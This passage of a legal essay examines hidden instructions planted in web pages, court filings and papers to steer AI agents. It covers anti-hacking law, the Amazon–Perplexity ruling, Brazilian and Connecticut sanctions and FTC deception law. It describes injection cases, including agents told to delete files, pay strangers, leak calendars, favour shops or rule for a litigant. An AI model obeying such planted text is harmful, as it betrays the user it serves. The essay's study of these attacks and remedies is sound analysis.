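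Other defensive instructions are meant only to detect AI visitors. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 that asked an AI system to include a particular phrase in its reply, for example in a job application, a forum post or a new account. Another 598 were honeypots, decoys that lead an automated visitor to reveal itself, for instance by contacting a certain address. Self-defense is easiest to justify when an agent has come to attack the site, because getting it to reveal itself or give up hurts nobody with legitimate business there.

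A defensive instruction can also protect the agent's user. The Palo Alto Networks report quotes many malicious instructions, so it opens with a visible note asking AI agents to treat the page as educational and not follow the commands in it. A law against addressing other people's agents would forbid that note.

### The case against them

Bailey's method is poorly targeted. A program that copies pages for a training collection usually just saves the text without carrying out instructions, so it won't print anything. A system that processes the page with a language model right away might follow the instructions, but many such systems are used by people who want a summary or an answer. Those people may have no connection with the company that scraped the site.

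It may not work on those systems either. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* describes a test in which ChatGPT and Perplexity summarized a page containing Bailey's text and ignored the instruction. If the pattern in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues holds, such instructions are most likely to harm people whose agents run on small models and read pages as plain text, and who can't afford defenses as good as a large AI company's.

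Page text that interferes with AI agents can harm people with disabilities more than most. An agent can read a badly designed form to a blind user and fill it in, or carry out a long series of clicks for someone who can't use a mouse. Bailey hid his text from screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud, but an agent that extracts text from the page's code may still receive it. His precaution can therefore fail a blind visitor who asks an agent to read the post. Bot detection has a similar flaw. A hidden test that catches a spammer sending out a thousand applications will also catch an applicant who uses an agent because typing is painful. It is unclear how many disabled people depend on agents, but a site owner can't tell which visitors do.

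Some owners also go too far. Palo Alto Networks found a page with hidden text instructing AI systems to stop scraping, followed by an attempt to make them delete every file on the machine. Unauthorized copying doesn't justify destroying files, and the machine might belong to someone who only wanted to read the page.

There is therefore a good case for defensive instructions that make requests, give warnings or make modest attempts at detection, but a poor case for any meant to damage the visitor. An owner who wants to turn agents away can say so in visible text, which would at least let users understand why their agents had stopped. Khodayari and colleagues argue for a better remedy, a standard for access rules that machines can read and owners can enforce.

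### Purpose or form

The measurements are a strong argument against banning these instructions by their form, for example by prohibiting any text that addresses AI systems and is invisible to people. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,795 carried an instruction to protect data, so such a ban would mostly catch owners defending their own sites. It would miss the website in the Palo Alto Networks report that impersonated a betting company and promoted itself to AI systems with visible text in its footer. A thief could also evade the ban by quickly moving a hidden instruction to a visible footer, which few people read.

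Purpose is a better guide, and Palo Alto Networks grades instructions by it. It rates playful or protective instructions as low in severity, manipulated reviews and hiring decisions as medium, fraud as high, and the destruction of data as critical. But it also rates making an assistant refuse to process a page as medium, while Google doesn't count ordinary attempts to turn agents away as malicious. In the largest sample, researchers couldn't identify any purpose for 2,632 of the instructions. A court would have the same difficulty, and defendants would probably claim they were joking, experimenting or defending their copyright.

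A more practical test is what would happen to the person who runs the agent if the agent obeyed. A court can usually judge that from the text and the surrounding page, without establishing a motive. If a scraper leaves when a site owner asks it to, the company running it has an unfinished task on pages the owner didn't want copied. Sending the scraper to a page that never finishes loading is worse, because it is meant to waste the company's money. A shop that tells agents to prefer its products takes away the impartial advice the shopper asked for, and a stranger who posts instructions to agents in a comment section takes the shopper's money. Motive and disguise could then raise or lower the penalty, with white text on a white background punished more heavily than a line in a header.

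Regulators would probably find self-promotion easier to tackle than theft. The companies in Microsoft's study are established businesses that a regulator can contact, whereas the people behind the fake license fee can put up another website under a new name. Microsoft also traced the self-promotion to freely available tools that marketers advertise for this purpose, so action against a few toolmakers could stop many of these instructions.

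## Is planting an instruction unauthorized access to a computer?

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), mostly punishes people for entering computers they have no right to enter. A shop that hides instructions to AI agents in its product page can argue that it never entered anyone else's computer, because the shopper's agent came to the page, read it and acted on it. The CFAA is therefore a poor fit for planted instructions that steal data or money. It fits instructions that destroy files much better, because one provision covers commands that cause damage and doesn't require the sender to enter a computer.

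### What the Act requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. Three of its provisions could apply to a planted instruction.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | Intentional access | The person obtains information |
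| (a)(4) | The same | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | The access furthers the fraud and the person obtains something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Knowing transmission, intentional damage | Damage, without authorization, to a protected computer |

All three apply to practically any computer that connects to the internet, including a smart speaker, a laptop running an agent and the agent maker's servers.

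### The gates in *Van Buren*

The first two provisions depend on the word "access". The leading case on its meaning is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a license plate in a law enforcement database for a man who had promised him about $5,000 and was secretly working with the FBI. Police policy allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted Van Buren under the CFAA, and he received an 18-month sentence.

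The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Van Buren had a valid login and the right to look up license plates, so his corrupt reason for doing it was irrelevant under this statute. Under what the Court called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a part of it such as a file or folder. If purpose mattered, the Court warned, an employee who checked sports scores on a work computer could be a criminal.

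Under this test, a stranger who posts a payment instruction in a business's comment section does not seem to pass through a closed gate. The comment form was open to everyone, and the agent then visited a public page and entered its user's bank account with the user's own login. Only the purpose of the payment was wrong, and *Van Buren* makes purpose irrelevant. An author who publishes the instruction on their own site is in an even stronger position, because they have not entered anyone else's computer.

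### Two arguments for calling it hacking

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that prompt injection can be unauthorized access. He is writing about people who type hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves, for example to make it write malicious code. He treats the maker's restrictions on what the chatbot will produce as a technological gate of the kind the Supreme Court described, so a user who deliberately gets around them has passed a closed gate. He counts the forbidden answer as information the user obtained, even if the model composed it on the spot. He also takes an elaborate prompt that serves no purpose except getting around the restrictions as evidence of intent.

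Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, classifies this as exceeding authorized access because the user is allowed to use the chatbot but reaches parts of it that the developers had closed off. He wants prosecutors to pursue only the harmful and dangerous cases.

The weakest step in the argument is treating the restriction as a gate. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that someone who gets around a filter is misusing a system they may lawfully use, not entering a new area of it. That is the more natural reading of *Van Buren*, because training makes a model less likely to give certain answers but doesn't store them in a separate area closed to the user.

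The argument is in some ways stronger when a stranger plants the instruction. A chatbot's user has permission to talk to it, whereas the stranger has no permission to use the victim's agent. If the agent emails out its user's calendar, that information is also more like the contents of a locked folder. But because the stranger never logs in to the agent or sends it a prompt, it is harder to argue that the stranger accessed it.

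Kilovaty also compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. He relies on law professor Kerr (2016), whose work the *Van Buren* opinion cited five times, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

Kerr argues that computer trespass, like physical trespass, depends on shared expectations about a place. A website is open to everyone by default, much like a shop. The owner closes part of it by requiring authentication, such as a password, which limits entry to particular people. Weaker obstacles are only "speed bumps". For example, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors shows every visitor what to type, so Kerr doesn't think a program that solves it is trespassing.

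Anyone who gets past authentication without permission is trespassing, whether they use a stolen password or a flaw in the software. SQL injection uses a flaw, since the attacker's commands make a badly configured server open its private database. This kind of access is unauthorized even though the software allowed it, and Kerr compares it to entering a building through a window or chimney.

A planted instruction resembles SQL injection because a machine treats an outsider's text as a command, and the outsider gets to use something private. Another of Kerr's examples, the copied login code, is even closer. Websites often store a code in a person's browser to keep them logged in, and Kerr thinks that someone who copies and uses this code is trespassing, because it works as a temporary password. A stranger who hijacks an agent that is already logged in to its user's email gets much the same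 benefit without copying anything.

A planted instruction differs from both examples in two ways. The SQL attacker and the thief of the login code send requests to the computer they break into, while the author of a web page waits for an agent to fetch it. It is also harder to say that the agent's software is working contrary to its intended function. A database should never run text from a form as a command, but an agent often should let a page affect its next step, for example when the agent reads there that the form it needs has moved. Kerr's reasoning is therefore most convincing when the instruction makes the agent use its user's login for something unrelated to the page, and least convincing when the instruction only influences a recommendation.

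### Crimes committed through somebody else's software

Khanna concludes in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the Act doesn't cover indirect prompt injection because the elements of the crime are split between the agent and the person who planted the instruction. The agent enters its user's accounts, but it has permission to do so and, as software, can't form criminal intent. The person who planted the instruction has that intent but never enters the accounts.

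That conclusion is premature, at least for criminal cases. Section 2(b) of the same title of the U.S. Code punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they had performed it directly. If the stranger had logged in to the victim's bank account and sent the payment, that would plainly have been unauthorized access, and using the victim's agent to do it shouldn't be a defense. On this theory, the agent doesn't need to have criminal intent, because the law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an unwitting person.

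The best-known early CFAA case also involved software that acted on its own. Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Morris wrote the program that accessed those computers, whereas a hijacker uses someone else's agent, which has a valid login. To find unauthorized access, a court would have to decide that the agent lost its user's permission when it began to follow the hijacker's instruction.

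Section 2(b) applies only to crimes, so a victim who sues needs another legal basis. Schwarz, in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, describes a case in which the airline Ryanair sued the travel company Booking over data collected from a part of Ryanair's website that required a login. The court held that a company that directs or induces someone else to violate the CFAA can itself be liable. This holding is of limited help to the victim of a planted instruction, because the person whose agent was hijacked has not violated the CFAA, so whoever planted the instruction has not induced a violation.

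### Whose permission counts

In the closest recent case, the agent did what its user wanted. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. The agent sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back its next instructions. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and sued in November 2025. The main dispute was over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent. Identifying itself would have allowed Amazon to block it.

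In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon through Comet. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* explains that she considered the access unauthorized because Amazon had refused it, even though the customers had agreed. She relied on an earlier case in which a company with permission from Facebook's users also needed permission from Facebook.

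The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order on August 4, 2026, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The judges held that Amazon would probably lose because the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and the agent was only the customer's tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The agent couldn't be the offender either, because the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company. The judges added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution.

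Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling concerns only the preliminary order, so the lawsuit can continue. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

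A hijacker and a prosecutor could both cite this decision. The hijacker would point out that an agent enters as its user, who has permission. The prosecutor would answer that the judges asked whether Perplexity had used the agent as a tool to enter Amazon's computers, and said that a company with more control over an agent might do so. A stranger who makes an agent abandon its user's task and send money has arguably taken that kind of control.

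In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) criticizes the decision for depending on where the software runs, since more and more agents run on their makers' servers. He would ask instead whose task the agent was carrying out. An agent maker would share the user's permission while the agent did the user's task, and lose it once the maker used the session for its own ends. Wu is writing about agent makers, but his test fits hijackers even better. An agent that pays a stranger's fake bill is carrying out the stranger's task, and the stranger has no right to enter the account.

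This is the best argument for applying (a)(2)(C) and (a)(4) to a hijacking, but a court would have to extend the Act to accept it. The Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. Later that month, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) wrote that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. Intent should be easier to establish with a planted instruction, because a person wrote it and the text often shows what they wanted.

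Under (a)(4), the author must also intend to defraud someone and obtain something of value. The stranger in the comment case clearly does both, as does the person who hides an order in a podcast and profits from the sale. The shop's intent is more doubtful, because the shopper receives a real product at the stated price. Prosecutors may prefer to charge a thief with wire fraud, which requires a fraudulent scheme but no access to a computer. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) predicts that prosecutors will add that charge when someone attacks an AI system.

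A scraper that ignores a defensive instruction on a public page is probably not violating the CFAA. In Kerr's view, a notice asking scrapers to leave is not a barrier to access, any more than the small print on a baseball ticket turns a spectator into a trespasser. Schwarz notes that the Ninth Circuit, in a case over LinkedIn profiles, treated the public parts of websites as having no limits on access.

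### Commands that cause damage

Section (a)(5)(A) covers a person who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. It does not require that the person accessed the computer without authorization.

Khanna doubts that ordinary language embedded in a page is on that list, and that its author knowingly transmits anything to the victim's computer, but neither doubt is very serious. The list includes "information", which surely covers an English sentence. The Act also doesn't require the person to knowingly transmit it *to* the damaged computer, only that the damage result from the transmission. Someone who puts up a web page knows that the server will send it to anyone who requests it. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* similarly classed some attacks on self-driving cars as the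 transmission of code that causes damage.

Khanna's other objection is that the agent's own decisions come between the text and the damage. This would help an author who had no reason to expect the result, but it should not help someone who wrote an instruction to delete files that the agent then followed.

The Act defines damage as harm to the "integrity or availability" of a computer system or of the data and programs on it. The definition omits confidentiality, which Congress did mention in the Act's extortion provision, so a leak of private data is probably not damage.

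| What the instruction makes the agent do | Is it damage? |
|---|---|
| Delete its user's files | Yes |
| Save a company in its memory as a trusted source | Arguably, since the stored data is less reliable |
| Load a page that never finishes | Perhaps, if this ties up the system |
| Email its user's calendar to a stranger | Probably not, since the data remains intact |
| Pay a stranger | Doubtful, since the bank's records are accurate |
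| Recommend a particular shop | Very unlikely |

Under (a)(5)(A), an author who destroys data on ten or more computers in a year can face up to ten years in prison for a first offense, which is a serious threat to people who try to punish scrapers. Palo Alto Networks found a website containing an instruction for AI systems to delete every file on the machine, which would be a straightforward example if a system ever obeyed it. A site owner who sends agents to an endless page takes a smaller risk, but might still have to explain why they did not intend to tie up somebody's system.

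Because the damage must be intentional, the provision might not cover a prankster who publishes a destructive command and assumes that no agent will follow it. The next paragraph of the Act, (a)(5)(B), punishes reckless damage, but only when the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. A merely reckless prankster can therefore escape both provisions. This gap is harder to defend than the one Khanna describes, because the prankster may have destroyed someone's files.

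### The $5,000 threshold

A victim can sue under the CFAA only if the violation caused one of five listed kinds of harm. Four are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. Nearly everyone else has to show losses of at least $5,000 in one year.

"Loss" covers the reasonable cost of responding to the offense and restoring data or systems, as well as lost revenue and similar costs if service was interrupted. It probably does not cover the price of an unwanted order. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described damage and loss as technological harms, such as corrupted files. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that some courts have relied on these remarks to bar civil claims.

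The $5,000 loss threshold favors companies that can afford to investigate. The district judge in the Perplexity case accepted that Amazon had spent far more than that on detecting and blocking Comet, much of it on employees' time. The Ninth Circuit did not review that finding. But in the Ryanair case, the court set aside a jury verdict against Booking because Ryanair had not proved enough loss.

The household in the podcast case might lose $40 and an afternoon. Ten thousand such households would together lose $400,000, but under the Act only the government may count losses from related conduct that affected other computers. Private victims therefore probably can't reach the $5,000 minimum by adding up small losses on ten thousand separate speakers. The Act also bars suits over negligently designed software, so the household could not use it to sue the maker of an assistant that was too easy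 to trick.

### Was Burger King hacking?

In 2017 a blog post, *Prosecute Burger King for Their Illegal Google Home Attacks in Their Ads*, called for arrests under the CFAA. It argued that a Google Home is a computer, that neither its owners nor Google had allowed Burger King to use it, and that getting around Google's block proved the company knew it was unwelcome. Price also wrote that Burger King had "hacked" the speakers, but named no hacking statute.

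Burger King came closer to accessing a computer than the author of a web page does, because it sent a command into people's homes and their speakers passed it on to Google's servers. But commenters on the blog post pointed out that the speaker answered anyone who talked to it. On Kerr's view, there was no authentication to bypass, since Google had published the wake phrase and everybody knew it. The blog's author replied that using a computer without permission is illegal even if it has no lock. That argument was easier to make in 2017, before *Van Buren*.

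The later versions of the commercial are more troublesome because they came after Google's block. In a similar dispute, Craigslist blocked the network addresses of 3Taps, which was copying its advertisements, and 3Taps switched to new addresses. The judge considered the block a real barrier and the access unauthorized. Kerr thinks the judge was wrong, because people change network addresses all the time for innocent reasons. Re-recording a commercial in a different voice to get past a block has no such explanation, so a court could distinguish the two cases.

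Even then, a prosecution would probably have failed. Burger King obtained no information from the speakers, which read a Wikipedia entry to the people in the room. The blog's author argued that the publicity was something of value, but (a)(4) also requires an intent to defraud. Although the company transmitted a command, the speakers worked normally afterward.

Toyota's Swedish airplane-mode advertisement would have carried more legal risk if it had run in the United States. Toyota intended to cut phones off from the network, and doing so impaired the availability of a system for anyone who had not agreed. The CFAA could therefore treat this road safety campaign more harshly than a hamburger commercial designed to annoy people.

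### Trespass to a speaker

Trespass to chattels is an older civil claim for interfering with someone's movable property. According to Schwarz, the Ninth Circuit named it in the LinkedIn case as an alternative for companies that object to scraping. It has no $5,000 threshold, but unlike trespass to land, it requires harm. For example, touching a stranger's car without harming it generally gives the owner no claim for damages.

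The leading case on computers is *Intel v. Hamidi*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2003. A former employee had emailed criticism of Intel to thousands of its workers. Intel lost because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. The court did not count the time employees spent reading and discussing the emails as an injury to the computers.

The same reasoning would defeat most claims against Burger King, since it annoyed people but did not harm their speakers. A page that made an agent delete files would satisfy the harm requirement. It is less certain that the stranger's payment instruction would, because the victim lost money but the computer kept working. Trespass to chattels therefore has much the same gap as the CFAA's definition of damage.

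### British and European law

The British statute deals with this problem more directly. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer "to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorized. They don't have to enter the computer themselves, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove damage. This wording fits both the stranger whose comment makes an agent open its user's bank account and the person who hid the order in the podcast well.

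Such a broad offense depends heavily on consent, because every web page causes its visitors' computers to perform functions. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager flooded his former employer with about five million emails. The High Court said that the owner of an email system ordinarily consents to receiving emails, but this consent doesn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system. A court could similarly hold that someone who sends an agent to read a page doesn't consent to instructions designed to take the agent over.

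Burger King's commercial would be a closer case in Britain than in the United States, because it caused smart speakers to run a program, which the Computer Misuse Act counts as a form of access. For broadcasts on the first day, the company could have argued that it believed the speakers' owners would not object. That argument would have been much harder to believe for broadcasts after Google blocked the commercial.

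Section 3 of the British Act also covers reckless pranksters. It punishes anyone who commits an act they know is unauthorized and either intends to impair a computer or its data or is reckless about doing so. The Act creates only criminal offenses, so a victim who wants compensation needs another legal basis for suing.

European Union law is closer to the American approach. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right when the offender infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Lawyers would have to argue over whether an agent's training to ignore planted instructions is a security measure, much like the dispute over Kilovaty's gate. The directive's offenses of damaging data and seriously hindering a system don't depend on a security measure, so an instruction to delete files is again the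 easiest case. Member states can go further than the directive requires.

### Changing the American statute

Khanna would close the gap by broadening the definition of "exceeds authorized access" to cover an authorized system that acts under compulsion and goes "outside the scope of the user's sanctioned objectives". He also proposes a separate duty for businesses to protect the agents they deploy against injection.

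His definition has two problems. It describes what happens to the agent but doesn't say that the person who wrote the instruction is the one exceeding access. It also makes a crime depend on the user's objectives, which the author of a page usually can't see. A site owner who persuades a scraper to leave has made it act outside its user's objectives, and so has a shop whose sales pitch gets an agent to buy something its user didn't want. The Supreme Court rejected the government's reading in *Van Buren* partly because it would have criminalized so much ordinary behavior.

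The British approach offers a better model. Congress could make it an offense to knowingly cause another person's computer or agent to disclose private data, spend money or alter files without the consent of someone entitled to give it. It could also criminalize recklessly causing the destruction of data, which would cover the prankster. These offenses would cover the stranger in the comment section and the person behind the podcast order, wherever the agent was running. They would exclude the site owner who asks scrapers to go away, and Jim Patton, who did not know his remark would make anyone's speaker do anything.

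## Is an instruction hidden from people a form of deception?

A shop that hides instructions to AI agents in its product page probably breaks no anti-hacking law, but it may be cheating the shopper. Deception law doesn't depend on unauthorized access to a computer. But it usually protects people from false beliefs, and only a machine reads a concealed instruction. In 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States punished people for concealed instructions without having to resolve this problem, because anyone who files papers in court owes the court honesty.

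### The Brazilian fines

On May 12, 2026, a labor judge in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers for white text on a white background in a worker's claim against his employer. According to Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, the text told any artificial intelligence to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other commands it had been given.

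The defendant is the one who contests a petition, so the instruction was most likely aimed at an AI tool that the employer's lawyer might use to draft the defense. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, describes the instruction in much the same way. Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* instead treats it as an attack on the court's own software. The employer never responded to the claim, so there was no defense for the instruction to affect.

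Accounts also differ on whether software or a person found the text. A court news item in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026) credits Galileu, an AI tool that helps staff in Brazilian labor courts review files and draft documents. Lerer credits a clerk who changed the font color. Both may be right, since a person would still have to check a passage that the software flagged.

The judge relied on the duty of good faith in Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure and on Article 77, which allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim's value for offending the dignity of justice. He set the fine at 10%, or about R$84,250. Sagin explains that he kept it to half the maximum partly because there was no actual harm. The lack of harm was not a defense, though, because the judge considered the wrong complete once the lawyers had filed the document.

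The result is fair, but the fine could be overturned on appeal. Article 77 generally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar, and it contains no exception for sabotage. The judge reasoned that the exemption protects lawyers' independence when they represent clients, and that sabotaging the court isn't representation. He didn't fine the client, who had not written the petition.

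CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a guidance note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, says that judges must give a warning before they impose an Article 77 fine. It suggests that they first ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt.

The note, issued a week before the Parauapebas ruling, treats hidden prompts as intentional fraud, unlike the more familiar problem of lawyers citing rulings that an AI tool invented, which it treats as carelessness. It also suggests that a hidden prompt could be the crime of procedural fraud, which requires an intent to mislead a judge or an expert. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the author was trying to mislead a person through the software.

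The note's advice on AI is inconsistent. It tells judges never to let AI decide the merits of a case, but includes a sample prompt that has the AI draft a section imposing the maximum fine on whoever planted the text. Acre's state courts adopted the note in July, according to TJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

In early July, Bahia's regional labor court, the TRT da 5ª Região, fined a lawyer 10% of the value of the case plus R$30,000 for an appeal that ended with a line of white text telling the reader to grant everything the appeal requested. Galileu flagged the line, and staff made it visible by pasting the text into a word processor. The court also notified the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors.

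The judge who wrote the decision wanted to fine the client too, but her two colleagues outvoted her because he had played no part in the trick. The court then ignored the hidden line, considered the appeal on the evidence, and awarded the client overtime that the lower court had refused.

Other Brazilian authorities have been just as strict. In Paraíba, an appeal judge refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026). Rondônia's bar association provisionally suspended a lawyer before receiving formal notice of the case (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026).

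In the first case at Brazil's Supreme Court, a lawyer hid more than 400 words of argument for his client and suggested how the case should come out, according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*. He admitted it and said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not addressed his point. On September 25, two justices voted to fine him R$3,242. One of them, Cristiano Zanin, said he doesn't use AI to analyze cases. Less than a week later, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000, according to Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*.

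The hidden arguments in the first Supreme Court case were improper because the other side couldn't see or answer them. The lawyer could have put the same arguments in black text without breaking any rule.

### The Connecticut plaintiff and his "audit"

An American judge gave the same reason in August. Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, had asked the court for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond in time. The chief clerk refused. In July, Elliott filed another motion with instructions in tiny white type for any AI model to agree with the filing and work toward reversing the refusal.

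The court noticed odd stretches of white space in his filings and ordered him to explain. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), he then hid more messages, including one on the morning of the hearing that said he hoped nobody could see it.

Judge Walter Spader let the lawsuit continue but took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. The judge based the sanction on the court's authority over its own proceedings, the duty of candor, and the rule that whoever signs a filing vouches for its good faith. He found no American decision on the point and drew on the Parauapebas ruling.

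He wrote that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) also quotes his comparison with a party who arranges for an automated agent to secretly contact a juror during a trial. The comparison works even though the court doesn't use AI to process documents, because trying to influence a juror is improper whether or not the juror listens.

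Elliott said he was auditing the court's use of AI. He told the judge he had meant to put the instructions in only one filing and had copied them into a second by mistake, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). He described the later messages as a joke. In an email to Koebler, he argued that the instruction could do no harm because nobody would ever find the text if the court had no AI system, and the audit would have worked if it had one.

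That argument doesn't account for the defendant's lawyers, who might have received a slanted AI summary of the motion. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a court's system would obey Elliott's instruction, which would have won him the motion. An auditor could instead have asked for an odd but harmless word, which would have revealed an AI-drafted ruling without changing the result.

None of these hidden instructions is known to have changed a decision. Judges could punish the attempts because the people who filed the documents already owed the court a duty of honesty. A shop owes no such duty to an AI agent, so its liability depends on what it does to the agent's user or to competing shops.

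### Hidden prompts in research papers

Researchers have a similar duty of honesty when they publish, and scientific conferences enforce it themselves. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some draft papers contained hidden requests for positive reviews. The report was especially embarrassing in computer science, where reviewers were already suspected of letting AI do their work. One professor defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules.

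The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected that kind of excuse. It called hidden prompts scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not supposed to write their reviews with AI. It compared hiding a prompt to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. The trap excuse also has the same weakness as Elliott's audit, because a trap doesn't need to request praise.

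In 2026, ICML also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling any AI system to include particular phrases in its review. The phrases exposed reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, and the conference rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted. The hidden text probably misled some reviewers about how closely the conference was watching them, but it didn't favor any paper or put reviewers who kept the agreement at risk. A rule that treats all hidden text as deception would apply to the conference as well as to the authors it was policing.

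### Four tests for ordinary commerce

A business that hides an instruction from its customers is subject to several laws. They differ mainly in whether a violation requires that someone actually believed something false.

| Law | Who must be misled | Is actual loss necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, deception | Reasonable consumers, but a likelihood is enough | No |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The average consumer, but a likelihood is enough | No |
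| Common-law fraud | The victim, who must have relied on a false statement | Yes |
| British Fraud Act 2006 | Nobody, if the author dishonestly made a false representation for gain or to cause loss | No |

### The American test for deception

Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

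The hidden line on the shop's page can mislead shoppers through the agent's answer, even though they never see the line itself. A shopper who asks for the best product at a given price will assume that the agent has compared the products. If the agent names one because the shop told it to, the shopper acts on a false belief about where the advice came from.

The FTC treats disguised advertising as deceptive even when every statement about the product is true. Its 2015 policy on deceptively formatted advertisements covers commercial messages that look like news or independent reviews. Since 2002 it has urged search engines to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones. An AI agent's recommendation is misleading in much the same way if a shop dictated it through a hidden instruction.

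The shop could argue that it never told the shopper anything, since the agent made the recommendation. This argument is serious but would probably fail, because the FTC has long held companies responsible for giving others the means to deceive, and here the shop also wrote the instruction that the agent followed.

The shop might also argue that reasonable shoppers know agents can be manipulated and don't trust them completely. That argument will get stronger as manipulation becomes better known, which would reward the companies that made it common. The FTC could answer that knowing about the general risk doesn't help a shopper recognize a particular manipulated answer.

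Hiding the instruction matters less under this test than it does in court. Elliott's opponent would have read a visible instruction and objected to it, but a shopper who sends an agent doesn't read the page, so a visible instruction in the footer would produce an equally misleading recommendation. Concealment is still useful evidence of the shop's intent, but the FTC can prove deception without it.

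Ordinary sales talk, such as a shop's boast that its drill is the best on the market, has to stay lawful even if an agent gives it too much weight. The shop's text becomes arguably deceptive when it replaces the agent's own comparison of the products.

Some instructions fit better under the FTC's power over unfair practices, which doesn't require a false belief. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. An instruction to delete a user's files easily meets these conditions. The shop's instruction may meet them too, because a small loss to each of many shoppers can amount to a substantial injury.

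The FTC's penalties are limited. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering money for consumers directly through the courts. For a first offense, the FTC can often do little more than order the company to stop and seek fines if it disobeys. That might be enough to deter the companies Microsoft caught planting recommendations in AI assistants' memories, because they have reputations to lose.

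A rival shop that loses sales can't sue under the FTC Act. It could sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal trademark statute, but only over a false or misleading description of fact. "Recommend this shop" doesn't describe any fact, so the rival would have a stronger claim if the hidden text falsely stated that the rival's products had been recalled.

### Keywords and metatags

Website owners were hiding text for machines to read long before AI agents existed. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that white-on-white text was a search engine trick 25 years ago. Owners filled their pages with popular search terms that visitors couldn't see, hoping to rank higher in the results. Search companies mostly punished this themselves. In 2006, for example, Google briefly removed BMW's German website from its results over pages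 full of keywords that ordinary visitors never saw.

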